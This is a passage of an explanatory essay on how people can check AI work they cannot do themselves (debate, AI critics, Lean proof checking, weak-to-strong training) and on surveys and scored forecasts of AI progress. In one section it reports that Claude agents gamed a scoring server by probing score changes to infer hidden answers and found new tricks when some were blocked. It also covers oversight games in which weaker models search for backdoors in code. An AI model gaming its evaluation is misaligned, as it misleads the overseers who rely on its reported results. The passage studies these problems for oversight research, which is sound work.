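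Nobody has repeated the comparison with current agents. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers early in the year. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how METR asked the question. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could see public examples of work by two of them and was confident that both were exaggerating.

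METR's own staff reported smaller gains than any other group. METR tentatively suggests that they adjusted their answers because they knew about the earlier trial. If so, feedback from a single experiment may have improved their estimates, although they may also have overcorrected. The estimate by Anthropic's staff of a fourfold gain in output comes from a poll without any such experimental feedback.

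### When AI gives the wrong answer

People also need to know which tasks they can trust AI with. Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, tested this in a randomised experiment with 758 management consultants at Boston Consulting Group. They ran it in 2023 with GPT-4, then the most capable model available. About half of the consultants worked on developing a new shoe, a job that suited the model. Those with AI completed 12.2% more of its 18 parts, worked about 25% faster and produced better answers.

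The other consultants had to recommend which of a company's brands had the most potential for growth. The right answer depended on details in interviews with company staff, although the spreadsheet appeared to contain everything they needed. The researchers had designed the task so that GPT-4 would get it wrong without careful guidance. Consultants without AI chose the right brand 84.5% of the time, compared with 70.6% for those with AI and 60% for those with AI and some training in how to use it. Averaged across the two AI groups, AI reduced the success rate by about 19 percentage points. The difference between those two groups could be due to chance, but the training clearly didn't raise the success rate to that of consultants without AI.

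Because the researchers chose a task they knew GPT-4 would fail, the 19 points don't measure how often AI misleads consultants in ordinary work. Newer models might well solve this case. The experiment does show that AI can mislead skilled people on a familiar kind of task that most of them would have got right alone.

The mistakes were also hard to spot from the writing. Graders who did not know the right answer rated how coherent and persuasive each recommendation was on a ten-point scale. Even among wrong answers, those written with AI scored around one and a half points higher than those written without it. A manager who judged the consultants' recommendations by the quality of the argument would have trusted some of the wrong ones more because of AI.

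### The missing experiment

No published trial appears to have tested whether frontier researchers lose understanding of their own models when they hand work to AI. The participants in these experiments were learners, open-source programmers, doctors and consultants, and most experiments measured their performance within hours. More broadly, *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes how controlled studies can measure what people learn but include few participants, while companies have usage data on huge numbers of people without a record of what they learn.

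A conventional trial would be hard to run at a frontier company, because staff who have not written code for months would be reluctant to give up AI, as METR's programmers were, and a company racing its competitors would be reluctant to ask them to. Instead, a company could let engineers keep using AI in their work, but choose some agent-written changes at random and require the engineers responsible to study and explain them before approval. It would handle the other changes as usual. Months later, it could plant faults in copies of both kinds of code and see how quickly the same engineers found them without AI. This would measure whether closer reading preserves understanding, and roughly how much time it takes. It would not show whether those engineers had become better or worse at forecasting what the next model will do.

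## Judging work one could not have done

Developers who can't retrace how an AI system did a piece of work may still be able to tell whether the result is right, because checking is often easier than doing. Most people would need a while to find two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051, but anyone can confirm in a minute that 83 × 97 works. The check is the same whether a person or a computer found the answer. Much of what developers have to judge is harder to check than this, so researchers have looked for ways to help people assess answers they couldn't have produced.

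### Debates and AI critics

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed having two AI systems argue for opposite answers while a person decides which has won. If exposing a lie is easier than defending one, as they hoped, the judge would not need to be able to answer the question alone.

Researchers usually test this idea by giving the debaters a text and hiding it from the judge. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Julian Michael and colleagues (2023) asked judges hard reading-comprehension questions with two possible answers, so guessing would be right half the time. Judges who followed a debate chose correctly 84% of the time. Those who heard from only one expert, who argued for the wrong answer half the time, were right 74% of the time. Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024) used AI debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*.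 Human judges were right 88% of the time with a debate and 60% with only the question. Weaker AI models acting as judges were right 76% and 48% of the time, respectively.

These are large gains, but the debaters' main advantage was that they had read the text. They could quote it, and one good quotation may settle a question about a story. A frontier model that reasons better than its judge has no such passage to quote. Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) tested weak models as judges of stronger ones. When the judges couldn't see the text, they did better with debate than without help. The results were mixed when the judges had the same information as the debaters, as with mathematics problems, which is closer to the situation developers face.

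Another approach is to have an AI point out flaws. William Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI found in 2022 that people noticed about 50% more flaws in summaries when they could read criticisms written by a model. Two years later, Nat McAleese and colleagues, also at OpenAI, trained a model to criticise code. On code with naturally occurring errors, reviewers preferred its criticisms to those written by people 63% of the time. The model also reported bugs that did not exist. People working with it caught about as many real bugs as it did alone but reported fewer false ones, so they apparently helped mainly by rejecting false alarms. The test code contained bugs that someone had inserted or already found, so the results don't show how well the critic would do on bugs that no reviewer can recognise.

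Joshua Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, estimated how oversight changes as the gap in ability grows. They had language models of different strengths play against one another, with one as overseer and the other trying to get past it, and rated them on the Elo scale used in chess. On that scale, the weaker player's chance of winning is

1 / (1 + 10^(*D*/400))

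where *D* is the difference in ratings. At a difference of 400 points, this is 1/11, or about 9%. But being 400 points better in general doesn't make a model 400 points better at every game. At a general gap of that size, the overseer won an estimated 52% of the time in a debate game but only 10% when it had to find a backdoor, a deliberately hidden security flaw, in code. These rates fell further when the overseen system was stronger. The figures come from curves fitted to contests between models, so they shouldn't be applied directly to people. The difference between the games is still informative, because finding a hidden flaw resembles a reviewer's job more than judging a debate does.

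Debate may also fail when an argument is long, a problem Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described in 2020. A dishonest debater can present many plausible steps with a mistake somewhere among them. The honest debater may know the conclusion is false but be unable to say which step is wrong, and the judge then has little reason to believe the objection.

### The gap that Anthropic's agents closed

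The experiment Anthropic published in April 2026 addressed the same difficulty. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues asked how to train a strong model using only the answers of a weaker one, which are often wrong. The weak model stands for people and the strong one for an AI more capable than they are. Both were small, freely available models, and the main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people would prefer.

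The score measures how much of the strong model's potential survives the bad teaching:

gap recovered = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (ceiling − teacher's accuracy)

The ceiling is the accuracy the strong model reaches when it trains on the right answers. Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 80%. A student that recovers 23% of that gap would be right 64.6% of the time, and one that recovers 97% would be right 79.4%.

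Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and their best result was 23%. Nine Claude agents then reached 97% in five days, working a combined 800 hours at a cost of about $18,000. The comparison was uneven because the agents' 800 hours equal twenty 40-hour weeks, and each agent started with the researchers' code and a different suggested direction. The agents could also submit answers to the scoring server as often as they liked, so they could practise on the test.

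The agents cheated in ways that none of the researchers had predicted. The researchers had removed the right answers from the agents' workspace, but an agent could work out the right answer to a question by changing only that answer and checking whether its score rose. On mathematics questions, agents found that the most common answer to a problem was often correct, so they could ignore the weak teacher. When the researchers blocked some of these tricks, the agents found others.

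To see whether the methods worked anyway, the researchers tried two of them on types of data the agents had not used to develop them. The best method recovered 94% of the gap in mathematics and 47% in coding, according to Import AI (2026), a newsletter. The other worked in mathematics but failed in coding. The researchers also tried a third method, which had recovered 78% of the original gap, on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system. It improved the result by half a point, which could easily be chance. Wen and colleagues suspect that their way of drawing out the model's opinions was partly responsible. A 97% score on small models was a poor guide to what would happen on a large one, though a single failed attempt doesn't show that the agents' methods can't work on large models.

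A more basic limit is that nobody can calculate the ceiling without the right answers, and people supervising an AI that knows more than they do won't have them. The researchers could measure their results only because they were testing on a problem that someone had already solved. Developers have no good theory of generalisation with which to predict whether a method that does well in such tests will also work in the real situation.

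The experiment also gives some reason for optimism about checking, since Wen and colleagues write that they spent far less time understanding and verifying the agents' methods than they would have needed to think of them. They don't expect this to last if training rewards only the score, and they suggest training agents to produce work that people can follow.

### What a proof checker guarantees

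Formal mathematics offers the best conditions for checking. The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, states that all non-trivial zeros of the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers, lie on the line of complex numbers with real part 1/2 (Maier, 2026, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*). The hypothesis puts the tightest possible limit on the error in mathematicians' estimate of how many primes lie below any given number.

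On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude. He had chosen the approach and steered the early work, but he wrote in his announcement that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the announcement at length. Alpöge published 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof, but no paper.

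The check works as follows:

1. The author writes the statement to be proved in Lean, using exact definitions.
2. The author writes the proof, and Lean expands it into elementary steps that leave nothing to the reader's intuition.
3. A small program called the kernel tests each step against the rules of logic and the results it has already accepted. One bad step is enough for it to reject the proof.
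4. Lean lists the axioms, or unproved assumptions, on which the result depends. If the author has covered a gap with an extra assumption, it appears in this list.

If the kernel accepts the proof and the list contains only the standard axioms, the statement follows from those axioms. Nobody has to apply Goldman's tests of an expert's honesty or record, because the guarantee doesn't depend on who wrote the proof. Nor does it weaken with length, even for a proof of 17 million lines.

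People still have to read the statement and the definitions behind it. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, gives a faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem as an example. The theorem is that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is at least 3. The faulty version looks right to most readers, but it is false because it refers to Lean's natural numbers, which include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts it as a well-formed statement, though nobody could prove it. A mistake that makes a hard theorem easy to prove is more dangerous, because Lean will then accept a proof of the wrong statement.

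This kind of reading can take a lot of work. Buzzard reports that the Lean statement of one famous theorem, the classification of finite simple groups, depends on about 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions, and that he had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the difficult ones carefully. In October, OpenAI released hundreds of mathematical results, about 290 of them with Lean code. In around 38 of these, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did, but someone who heard only that a paper came with checked code could easily have assumed so.

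The Riemann hypothesis was a much easier case. Its statement was already in Mathlib, a library of Lean mathematics that human experts check. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reproduces the two-line statement. It is that if the zeta function is zero at *s*, and *s* is neither 1 nor one of the numbers −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of *s* is 1/2. Experts had examined that statement before the proof existed, so nobody could have adjusted it to suit the proof.

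Outsiders confirmed the proof within a day. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), dozens of people compiled the code and obtained the same exported proof. Volunteers wrote a separate file containing Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis and none of Alpöge's code, and two independent tools confirmed that his theorem matched it exactly. Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, then accepted the exported proof. Sutherland recorded that one of them took 28 minutes on a powerful computer at MIT.

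The variety of checkers matters because a kernel can have bugs too. In 2026, AI models found several in Lean's kernel and in other checkers, and some people worried that an AI might exploit such a bug to pass off a false proof. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, writes that he has never seen an AI try this without being asked to. He still built a checker that comes with a proof, based on standard set theory, that it can't accept a false result. His checker was among those that accepted Alpöge's proof. Different people wrote these programs, so they are unlikely to share a mistake, and their agreement is much better evidence than agreement between copies of one AI model.

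### Knowing that a theorem is true without knowing why

The checks gave mathematicians almost no insight into the proof. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Buzzard as saying "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true". *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) offers a guide written with the help of three AI systems. Its draft of 22 November ran to 265 pages but still relied on thirteen hypotheses that it did not fully prove. By then Rubinstein, a professional number theorist, had confirmed the Lean proof with his own checks, so he could be certain that the argument was right before he had finished working out how it went.

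Some of the difficulty is probably temporary. Five days after the announcement, Luke Sernau, colleagues at Anthropic and Claude posted a version that passed the same kinds of checks in about 76,000 lines, less than half of one per cent of the original. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Alpöge later admitted he was joking when he said a written version would exceed 250,000 pages, and that he expected most of the material to be unnecessary. Formal checking can also help people towards understanding a proof. A team led by Johan Commelin earlier used Lean as a guide to verify and simplify a proof by Peter Scholze without fully understanding it, according to a presentation by Lean (2026).

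In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede argue that something counts as a proof only if people can share it, follow it and learn from it. This is a reasonable account of what mathematicians want from their subject, but it doesn't cast doubt on the result. Anyone who needs to know where the zeros are can now rely on the answer, but adapting the method to another problem requires knowing how it works, and so far the checks offer little help with that. Developers can likewise use code that passes every test, but the tests give them little basis for predicting what will happen when they change it.

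### An enzyme system with no known function

In September 2026, Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence that scientists adapted for editing genes. By early October nobody knew what the new system did. Hunt (2026) reports in *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did his doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called the discovery "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that his team there had shared with Claude. He did not accuse Anthropic of deliberate copying and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than the company suggested. Anthropic had told The New York Times that it did not train Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team could not read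 them.

The announcement combined several claims that need different checks. Anyone with the databases can confirm that the DNA pattern exists. Finding out what the enzymes do takes laboratory experiments, and even a good experiment tests only the functions someone has thought of. Novelty is even harder to confirm, because a search of published papers can't rule out that another group has the same result but hasn't published it. Outsiders would need the full record of the search and of the instructions people gave to learn how much the agents did by themselves.

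Mathematicians had known for 167 years what a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would have to establish, but nobody had written down in advance what would count as an important new enzyme system. Experts had to decide afterwards with incomplete information, and some of them had a stake in the answer. A better AI might have found the pattern in an hour, but biologists would still have faced the same questions.

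### How much of AI safety can be stated exactly

These cases suggest that people can check work they don't understand when they can state exactly what success means and test for it without trusting whoever did the work. Some of the software around a frontier model meets this condition. De Moura (2026), in *Lean*, describes how a general-purpose AI translated zlib, a widely used compression program, into Lean and proved that compressing and then decompressing any file smaller than a gigabyte returns the original. A user can rely on this without reading the code. But the theorem doesn't guarantee that compression makes files smaller, since a program that left every file unchanged would also satisfy it.

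Developers could use such proofs for parts of their safety systems. They might prove that an agent's software can't write to files outside one folder, or that a monitor receives every message the agent sends. Both proofs would still depend on assumptions about the hardware and about which routes for writing files or sending messages the model of the system includes. The work needed to produce such proofs is falling quickly. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, says that a formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took people about 20 years of combined work. In 2026 Anthropic's AI wrote a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, 13 million lines long, in 11 days.

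Easier proofs don't help with claims that nobody can state exactly. Exact statements about neural networks are possible when the inputs have a clear meaning. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues proved several properties of small networks, with 300 neurons each, designed to help aircraft avoid collisions. The inputs were quantities such as distance and speed, so the researchers could define dangerous situations with inequalities. A language model's inputs are text, and no formula picks out all the requests that would help someone make a weapon, or all the answers that would mislead a reader. People also disagree about many borderline cases.

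Developers can replace such claims with a score, as Wen and colleagues did. This makes progress measurable, but the score is only a proxy, and their agents found several ways to raise it without doing the intended task. Wen and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck in this kind of research is shifting from having ideas to designing good tests. Buzzard's warnings about Lean statements support a similar conclusion, since in both cases people can't yet hand over the job of deciding what to ask for.

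Many claims in a safety assessment are of this harder kind. A company might be able to prove that its monitor reads every message from an agent, but it has no exact definition of a dangerous message, so it can't prove that the monitor will recognise one. It has to estimate from tests how reliably the monitor will do so, and someone has to judge whether the tests resemble what the agent will meet in use.

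## Surveys and scored forecasts of AI progress

Nobody can prove in advance a forecast of what AI will be able to do, but unlike most safety assessments, a forecast can eventually be checked against a clear result. Few people have recorded such forecasts and later checked them. Much of the evidence comes instead from surveys, which show only what experts expect and how much they disagree.

### Three surveys of AI researchers

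In 2016, Katja Grace of AI Impacts emailed researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences and asked them when AI would reach various milestones. According to Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly*, 352 of them (21%) replied. She asked the same questions in 2022 and got 740 replies (17%), and AI Impacts ran a larger survey in 2023. Each time, AI Impacts asked when there would be an even chance that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It also asked when machines could take over every occupation.

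| Survey | Respondents | Median date for every task | Median date for every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 740 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

The forecast date for AI to do every task hardly moved in six years, then moved 13 years earlier in about one year. ChatGPT appeared between the last two surveys, so researchers had good reason to change their minds. But well-calibrated forecasters shouldn't be able to predict the direction of their next revision, because anyone who expects to give an earlier date next year has reason to give it now.

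Forecast dates for advanced AI have mostly moved earlier. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, found this shift in surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power. Two forecasting groups, the AI Futures Project and Sentinel, moved their dates earlier again in November 2026, as Croxton (2026) reported in *‘I was seriously wrong’*. Sarma and colleagues think the agreement between methods strengthens the evidence, but it probably does so only a little, because the people using these methods were all watching the same product releases.

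### The same question in different words

The two dates in each survey are inconsistent. An occupation is made up of tasks, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do every occupation too. The date for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks, but it was 69 to 104 years later.

Sarma and colleagues suggest that the occupation question is about economic deployment as well as ability. That doesn't fit the wording Alexander quotes, which is only about when machines "could be built" to do the work better and more cheaply. A likelier explanation is that respondents had just answered questions about particular occupations, and it is harder to say that machines will do everything by 2061 once you have pictured a surgeon at work.

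Respondents were also inconsistent about nearer events. In 2016, those asked when AI would have a 50% chance of passing one image-classification test said 2020. When asked for the chance that it would pass by 2026, they also said 50%.

The effect can be much larger for very unlikely events. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) cites a 2023 survey in which people estimated the chance of human extinction by 2100. The median was 5% when they answered as a percentage, but roughly 1 in 15 million, about 750,000 times lower, when they answered in the form "1 in X" and saw the odds of other rare events for comparison.

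Most people in these surveys probably had no settled view and made one up when asked, so the median of 2047 is weak evidence of when machines will outperform people at everything. Changes between surveys with the same wording are more informative, because the wording should distort both sets of answers in a similar way. The median's move from 2060 to 2047 is decent evidence that AI researchers became more impressed with AI.

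### A panel that forecasts every month

A better design is to ask the same people repeatedly about events whose outcomes can be checked. Since June 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute has done this with 339 experts, including highly cited AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and technical staff at frontier companies. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that participants spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey. The institute puts the same questions to members of the public and to superforecasters, who have outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitics.

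On many questions, panellists give a low, a middle and a high estimate, which reveals how unsure each of them is. The institute can then divide the total spread of the forecasts into two parts:

total variance = average variance within each expert's forecast + variance between the experts' central estimates

Suppose one expert expects a benchmark score of 60% and another expects 80%, and each forecast has a standard deviation of 10 points. The average variance within the forecasts is 10² = 100. The central estimates are both 10 points from their average of 70, so the variance between experts is also 100, or half of the total. In the real panel, 49% of the variation is within experts and 51% is between them.

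A government adviser who consults only one expert, however candid, will see a range that is about 30% too narrow on average, because the square root of 0.49 is 0.7. The adviser also cannot tell where that expert stands relative to the others.

Forecasts differed little between professions, and the differences were rarely statistically significant. People in the AI industry made similar forecasts to economists and policy researchers, so most of the disagreement was within professions rather than between insiders and outsiders. Leaders of frontier companies were an exception, predicting human-level or superhuman AI by 2026 to 2029, which most of the panel rejected.

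The institute asked experts to predict what panellists would say in 2030 about which scenario had come closest to reality. In a widely quoted result, it reported their answers as a 23% chance of "rapid" progress by 2030 and a 28% chance of slow progress. It changed the wording of its report after critics pointed out the difference.

The panel has since raised its forecast of how AI will rank among technologies by 2040. Its eighth survey, in April and May 2026, repeated a question that uses a ten-level scale, where electricity is level 8 and agriculture level 9. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the average expert's estimate rose from 7.86 to 8.06 in nine months, and the average superforecaster's from 7.50 to 7.89. About three-quarters of participants stayed within one level of their first answer.

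In the same survey, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. The survey defined this as a system that outperforms a very good professional at nearly all non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost. Assuming that happens, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. The panel therefore expected a milestone that excludes physical work slightly later than AI Impacts' respondents expected one that includes it. The two groups are different, but this mismatch is another reason not to take the exact years seriously.

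Some of the panel's short-range forecasts can already be compared with results. In spring 2026, experts expected that by the end of the year the best model would complete 3.4-hour software tasks with 80% reliability, up from 1.5 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR measured 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

The tenth survey, in June and July, collected forecasts under different assumptions. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert estimates that tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria will kill 500,000 people in 2050 if AI progress is rapid and 1.65 million if it is slow. Governments need such forecasts for planning, but at most one of these two can ever be scored, so the difference between them can't be checked.

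### Scoring the early forecasts

Alexander checked the AI Impacts milestones in 2023. The 2016 respondents had predicted six of the 32 milestones too early and six too late, and only one result fell outside their 90% range. The 2022 respondents did much worse. Nine milestones had happened, all before the respondents' median date, and eight came so early that respondents had given them less than a 10% chance of happening by then. Some had happened before the survey. For example, an AI beat professional poker players in 2019, but the 2022 respondents expected this to happen in 2027.

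The fact that all nine misses were early is less damning than it sounds. All the 2022 median dates were 2024 or later, so no milestone could have been late by 2023. Five of the nine are also closer to one surprise than to five, because ChatGPT achieved them all at once, three months after the survey closed. It was still a large surprise, since respondents had expected those five to take between four and ten years.

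In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt's research group at Berkeley set up a contest in which professional forecasters predicted the best scores on four benchmarks for each of the next four Junes. On MATH, a collection of competition problems, the best model was then scoring about 7%. The forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022, and the result was 50.3%. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, they expected 57.1% and the result was 67.5%. Both results were outside their 90% ranges. Video recognition scores were close to the forecast, while resistance to images altered to fool a model improved less than expected. Steinhardt said he would have done worse than the forecasters. His forecasts for 2023, made after seeing these results, were much closer.

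The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held in 2022, pitted specialists against generalists. Hadshar (2023), in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, describes how 80 superforecasters and 89 experts spent four months making forecasts, first alone and then in teams, with rewards for accuracy and for good written arguments. By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had an answer. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to four AI results that then happened:

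| Result | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

AI experts gave these results an average probability of 24.6%, compared with 9.7% for the superforecasters. Both groups underestimated the pace of progress, the superforecasters by much more.

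How strongly this favours the experts depends on how many separate events the table contains. The experts gave each result about two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. If the four results were independent, we could multiply these ratios, and the results together would be about 65 times as likely on the experts' view as on the superforecasters'. But all four depend on language models getting better at reasoning after 2022. If that was a single surprise, the right ratio is closer to three. Also, only five to nine AI specialists answered the questions about when advanced AI would arrive.

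Hadshar's data shows that even superforecasters contradict themselves on unfamiliar subjects. After the tournament, they put the chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in a single year at 3.8% by 2070 and 3% by 2100. The second figure should be at least as high as the first, because any such year before 2070 would also be before 2100.

The teams' written arguments help explain why they were slow. Hadshar compared some of their forecasts with estimates by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends. The superforecasters' median forecast for the cost of the most expensive AI experiment in 2024 was $35 million, below the $60 million that Epoch AI estimated for 2023. Several teams thought that costs had levelled off at around $10 million and expected companies to cut back, applying the usually reliable rule that rapid growth slows down.

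### Forecasts for 2025

The AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, surveyed 421 people about what would happen by the end of 2025, and Epoch AI published the results. Most respondents came through the website's newsletter and social media, so they did not represent experts in general. Nearly three-quarters said they had some experience in AI, though usually five years or less. Half of the respondents expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. The figures in brackets are the starting scores after OpenAI announced a new model, o3, which some respondents had seen before they answered.

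| Question | Starting point | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems) | 2% (24%) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified (real software faults) | 55% (71.7%) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| RE-Bench (AI research problems, where 1 is the human baseline) | 0.60 (0.61) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
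| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's biggest problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

These forecasts are good by the standards of the subject. The median forecast was nearly exact on two benchmarks and within 13 points on two others. It missed on Cybench partly because many respondents wrongly expected developers to avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test.

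The revenue forecast was much worse, partly because the starting figure was out of date. But even from the correct figure of about $6.4 billion, the doubling or tripling that many respondents expected within a year would have brought revenue to at most $19.2 billion. It grew almost fivefold. The respondents had unusually high expectations of AI and still underestimated how much people would pay for it.

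Respondents also estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its ratings of how dangerous its models were. They gave 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. All three ratings rose. The Brier scores are 0.16, 0.12 and 0.49, an average of 0.26, which is slightly worse than the 0.25 from always answering 50%. Three questions are far too few to measure forecasting skill, but people who could predict a benchmark score to within a point showed no obvious skill at predicting a safety assessment. According to Epoch AI, respondents mainly underestimated how much models could help non-experts with biological weapons.

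People who expected human-level AI by 2030 did no better or worse on the survey as a whole than people who expected it later, so the short-range questions did not settle the long-range argument. Someone can expect benchmark scores to rise quickly and still think that the benchmarks measure little of what matters. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* invited people to repeat the exercise, which will give a second year of results to compare.

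### Sixty per cent by 2040

In August and September 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about the Millennium Prize Problems, seven mathematical problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. Mathematicians had solved one of them. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) gives the median expert's probabilities that AI would solve another or substantially assist in solving it as 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Experts disagreed widely about 2040, with a quarter saying 30% or less and another quarter saying 81% or more.

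The Riemann hypothesis is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, and Alpöge and Claude proved it in November 2026. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that AI had already solved the problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, that September. The panel's forecast was still closer than most, since the more than 1,000 AI researchers who answered another AI Impacts survey in December 2024 gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a problem of this kind.

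An event with a 60% chance happens more often than not, so its happening can't by itself show that a 60% forecast was too low. If the question resolves as "yes", the median expert, who said 60%, will get a Brier score of 0.16, and someone who said 95% will get 0.0025. As with any single score, the difference could be luck.

The timing is more informative. Suppose we had thought it equally likely that the panel was right to give a 10% chance by 2027 and that the true chance was 50%. A success in 2026 would raise our confidence in the higher figure from 50% to

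0.5 / (0.5 + 0.1) ≈ 83%

The panel's 10% was for the Clay Institute accepting a solution, not just for AI finding a proof. The Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* explains that the question resolves only on that acceptance. The solution must appear in a suitable publication, at least two years must pass, and mathematicians must generally accept it. Five specialists would also have to agree that the AI's part was original, important and probably impossible without AI. If experts would have given a 25% chance to a proof alone by 2027, the same calculation gives 67% rather than 83%.

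Because of the two-year rule, the 2027 question will almost certainly resolve as "no". The median expert's forecast of 10% will then receive an excellent score of 0.01, even though AI solved two of the problems in 2026. Dan Mayland, the superforecaster interviewed in that article, noticed the rule and gave only 2% for 2027. He also gave 40% for 2030, twice the median, and 80% for 2040. These later forecasts are better evidence of what he expected from AI, because his 2027 score will reflect his attention to the rule.

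Wording can also make a forecasting question harder to satisfy. Metaculus (2024), a forecasting website, asks when an AI "operating independently" will solve one of the problems and have its solution published in a mathematics journal. In mid-2026 the median answer from only 17 forecasters was December 2035. The Riemann proof may not count under this wording, even once a journal publishes it, because Alpöge guided the early work.

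The panellists' reasons are perhaps more useful than their numbers. Those who gave high probabilities often cited Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who had said in January 2025 that his company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one of the problems and might need a year or a year and a half. Those who gave low probabilities tended to ignore this or dismiss it as company talk. They pointed out that people had solved only one of the seven in 25 years, or argued that AI could apply known techniques but not invent new ones. Hassabis could see results that outsiders couldn't, and in this case his optimism was a better guide than the historical rate, though the first AI to solve one of the problems came from another company.

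### Forecasts that ran too fast

Grey and Segerie write in *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) that capabilities often emerge faster than experts expect. Most benchmark forecasts since 2021 fit this pattern, but some of the best-known predictions about AI expected progress sooner than it came.

In 2016, John Zimmer, a co-founder of the ride-hailing company Lyft, predicted that driverless cars would provide most of its rides within five years. At the end of 2024, they provided about 0.27% of ride-hailing trips in the United States. Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Hospitals still train and employ radiologists. Hinton's forecast depended partly on neural networks, which he knew well, but also on what else radiologists do and how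 hospitals adopt new tools, which were outside his expertise.

By September 2026, the small website AI Forecast Ledger had graded five prominent predictions in *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) and found that four had missed. These were Hinton's prediction and the predictions that AI would write 90% of code by 2025, that AI agents would join the workforce that year, and that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The prediction that AI would achieve a gold-medal score at the mathematical olympiad was correct.

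A month later, Todd reached almost the opposite conclusion. He found that nearly everyone had predicted slower progress than occurred over the previous 18 months, and that the company leaders had predicted only slightly faster progress. In his view, things the leaders said would take six months took between six and 18. The prediction about code fits this reasonably well. In March 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said it would come true in three to six months. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code in Anthropic's main codebase, but not of all code worldwide.

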